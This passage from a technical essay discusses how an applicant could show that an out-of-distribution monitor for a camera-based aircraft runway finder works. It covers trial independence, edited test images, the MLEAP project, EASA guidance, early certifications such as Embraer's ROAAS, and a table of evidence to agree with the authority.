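A monitor that detects the snow in one image will probably detect it in the next, so images from the same approach are not independent trials. If the applicant counted all 1,200 images from a two-minute approach as trials, the formula would give a miss rate of at most 0.25% from a single flight. In the extreme case, the whole approach counts as one trial, and one success supports only a miss rate below 95%. DLR's flight with tape over the lens was likewise a single trial.

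Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if the monitor's results within one approach are no more alike than results from different approaches, and 1 if they are always the same. For k approaches with s images each, the effective number of independent trials is roughly

n_eff = (k × s) / (1 + (s − 1) × ρ)

Twenty approaches with 1,200 images each produce 24,000 images. If ρ is 0.5, n_eff is only about 40, and the bound is around 7.5%. Treating every image as an independent trial would give a bound of 0.0125%.

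Whole approaches may not be independent trials either. Three hundred approaches to one Finnish airport in one January share a runway and perhaps a single type of snow. The applicant should therefore agree with the authority on what counts as a trial before it collects any data. If it gets this wrong, it may have to wait ten months to collect more images of snow.

### Artificial images

Simulation and image editing can supply some of the missing trials. For example, engineers can add snow to recorded images of dry runways, which also gives them a matching image without snow for every test. But the monitor may react to traces of the editing instead of the snow. To check for this, engineers can edit some images without adding snow, perhaps by replacing the runway surface with a copy of dry asphalt. If the monitor flags 99% of the images with added snow but also 40% of the edited dry ones, the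 99% is poor evidence that it would detect real snow.

EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that an AI-based tool should be qualified, meaning formally shown to be fit for its purpose, if a safety-related activity relies on its output without independent verification. This may apply to an AI tool used to edit images. For a few thousand edited images, having people check every one may be easier than qualifying the tool.

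### What MLEAP found

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on MLEAP, the EU-funded project on data, generalisation and robustness. In May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarised the results in *MLEAP*. The team used three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage in images of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

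The work on data coverage drew on more than 80 references. The team identified over fifteen factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative, then tried methods on small data sets, larger ones and finally the three applications. None of the methods could isolate even a subset of the factors. Galibert and colleagues call the information from these methods "fuzzy" and say that experts still have to analyse it carefully, but they consider the methods helpful for structuring an assessment. In their general procedure, engineers use the ODD to specify the data before collecting it, then use the trained model's behaviour to correct the data set.

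Galibert and colleagues found that some measures that should in theory predict a model's performance on new data correlate negatively with it, so a model with a better value may do worse. They also warn against common mistakes such as splitting the data poorly, which could spoil a test of the monitor too. If images from one snowy approach are used both to set the alarm threshold and to test it, the measured miss rate will be too low.

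The part on robustness covers ways to verify that a model's performance stays stable when its inputs are corrupted or noisy. It comes closest to the monitor's task because it includes edge cases, corner cases and outliers. However, it concerns how well the model copes with unusual inputs, whereas a monitor has to detect them.

None of the project's three tasks covers monitoring in operation, so MLEAP gives the applicant no target rate or standard test set to cite. Its conclusions do not bind EASA either. But the summary does mention a classification of disturbances in images that would be useful for planning a test set:

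| Level of disturbance | Possible test for the runway finder's monitor |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Sensor noise, a smear on the lens |
| Domain | Snow across the whole landscape |
| Object | The new greenhouses |
| Scene | A ploughed road beside a snow-covered runway |
| Scenario | A snow shower that begins during the approach |

An applicant with thousands of noisy images but none of a road beside a runway would notice the gap at once. It may already have some of the images it needs. According to Galibert and colleagues, EASA's guidelines treat outliers and OoD inputs as part of robustness, so the applicant could reuse images from the network's robustness tests to test the monitor.

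### Whether EASA should prescribe more

EASA seems to prefer to wait for experience in service. In Issue 02, it writes that it expects best practices for continuous safety assessment to emerge from that experience, which would then allow it to add objectives or means of compliance.

Leaving methods open makes sense because monitoring techniques are still changing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the network's internal representation contains the content needed for a prediction and reports which elements are missing. A distance measure only reports that an image is unusual. The paper presents this monitor as a way to fill a gap in EASA's guidance. It also lists the work remaining before the monitor could support certification, including formally specifying which elements should be present and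 checking that they stay stable when engineers retrain the model. If EASA had prescribed a distance measure in 2024, an applicant with this newer monitor might have had to argue for an exception.

EASA also probably could not find a single method to prescribe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic literature review that found no single certification method sufficient at all levels of criticality. Runtime monitoring and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, each met only some of the certification objectives.

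Developers also have a reasonable complaint. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner and colleagues write that there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for achieving EASA's objectives. Their paper is mainly about defining the OD and ODD, not about monitors, but the complaint applies to EXP-05 at least as well. They developed their own framework in response, and Stefani and colleagues did the same for ODD coverage. Researchers can therefore fill gaps without EASA, but an applicant who adopts one of these frameworks still cannot know whether EASA will accept the result.

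Changing techniques are a convincing reason not to prescribe detection methods, but a much weaker reason not to prescribe performance criteria. EASA could leave the choice of detector open and still specify how to report its performance. For example, it could ask for a miss rate and a false-alarm rate with confidence bounds, a justified definition of an independent trial, and separate results for each kind of input. These requirements could apply to an autoencoder or a brightness check. Each project's safety assessment could still set the permitted rates.

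### The first certification projects

Real projects should help settle the dispute, but little about them is public. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that runway overrun alerting might be certified first and traffic detection next, over the following 12 months.

On 29 December 2025, Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC (2025), announced a special condition for AI in aircraft, including neural networks and machine learning, and tied it to the certification of Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS). AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reported in July that EASA had approved the system after ANAC certified it.

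Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) explains that during the final approach, Embraer's ROAAS continuously recalculates whether the available runway is long enough, using the aircraft's speed, mass, flap setting and braking capability and the runway condition. If there is a risk of an overrun, it alerts the crew, who can go around or, after landing, adjust the braking.

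The Brazilian case suggests that an authority and an applicant can agree on requirements for one project before general rules exist, which supports EASA's approach. But it is weak evidence about monitors, because the pilots still make the decision and the reported inputs are a short list of measurements, whose boundaries EASA considers relatively simple to monitor.

It is also unclear whether EASA treated the system as machine learning. Le Journal de l'Aviation does not mention machine learning, AIN refers to "predictive algorithms", and Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) calls the system "energy-based". ANAC clearly connected it with AI, but EASA may have assessed it on another basis, so it would be premature to count the July approval as a test of Issue 02.

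Camera-based traffic detection, as in EASA's second project with Daedalean, would be a better test because its monitor would face the same difficulty as the runway finder's. It is unclear whether EASA has approved such a system. An approval would help the next applicant only if EASA or the company published the supporting evidence, including the test set and the miss rate that EASA accepted. Otherwise, Werner and colleagues' complaint would still apply.

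### Building the argument

Without an agreed method, the applicant needs a clear argument that connects its tests to the hazards. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) offer a possible structure for this argument in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the FAA. Their example is a hypothetical system that uses three cameras and neural networks to align an aircraft with the runway's centreline after touchdown. They assume DAL A, which EASA would not initially accept, to make the example a demanding test of their approach.

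The approach rests on three "overarching properties": intent, correctness and innocuity. For the runway finder's monitor, intent would mean that the written requirements capture what the pilot needs, such as a warning about snow in time to go around. Correctness would mean that the monitor meets those requirements in the foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity would mean that anything else the monitor does has no unacceptable effect on safety. The applicant breaks each claim into premises and provides evidence for each premise.

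This structure would require the applicant to state assumptions that a test report can leave unstated, such as the claim that 300 approaches were independent. Paul and colleagues report that the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as a foundation for an alternative means of compliance, but they acknowledge that the approach needs further work, and their study is not FAA policy. An applicant in Europe would have to agree with EASA on using the approach.

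### Evidence an applicant could offer now

EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges between authorities and applicants to avoid late surprises in certification. For the monitor, these exchanges should take place before the applicant collects test images. Issue 02 provides a basis for much of the evidence below, but the applicant would have to agree on nearly every number with the authority.

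| Evidence | Basis in guidance | To agree with the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements for the monitor | DA-02, with validation under DA-07 | Detection rate, false-alarm limit and delay |
| Safety assessment that includes inputs from outside the OD and ODD | SA-01, MOC-SA-01-3 | Assumed share of approaches outside the ODD, and how often the network fails there |
| List of failures, with the monitor as a means of detection | MOC-SA-01-6 | How much credit the monitor earns in the probability calculation |
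| Tests at the limits of measured parameters, with an analysis of sensor errors | MOC-SA-01-9 and traditional safety methods | Allowance for measurement error |
| Set of out-of-domain test images | None specific to monitors | Kinds of input, number of each, and share of artificial images |
| Miss and false-alarm rates with upper bounds | MOC-SA-01-7, by analogy with the learned function | Confidence level, and what counts as an independent trial |
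| Joint errors of the network and the monitor | MOC-SA-01-9, where the safety assessment requires independence | Acceptable correlation |
| Results for kinds of input held back during design | None | Whether this evidence counts, and who chooses the kinds |
| Learning assurance for a learned detector | Learning assurance objectives | How to apply objectives about an ODD to a model that must recognise inputs outside one |
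| Trials of the alerts with pilots | EXP-18 and EXP-19, where they apply | Warning time and tolerable rate of nuisance alerts |
| Plan for checking the assumptions in service | SA-02, SA-03, EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Thresholds, evaluation periods and access to operators' data |
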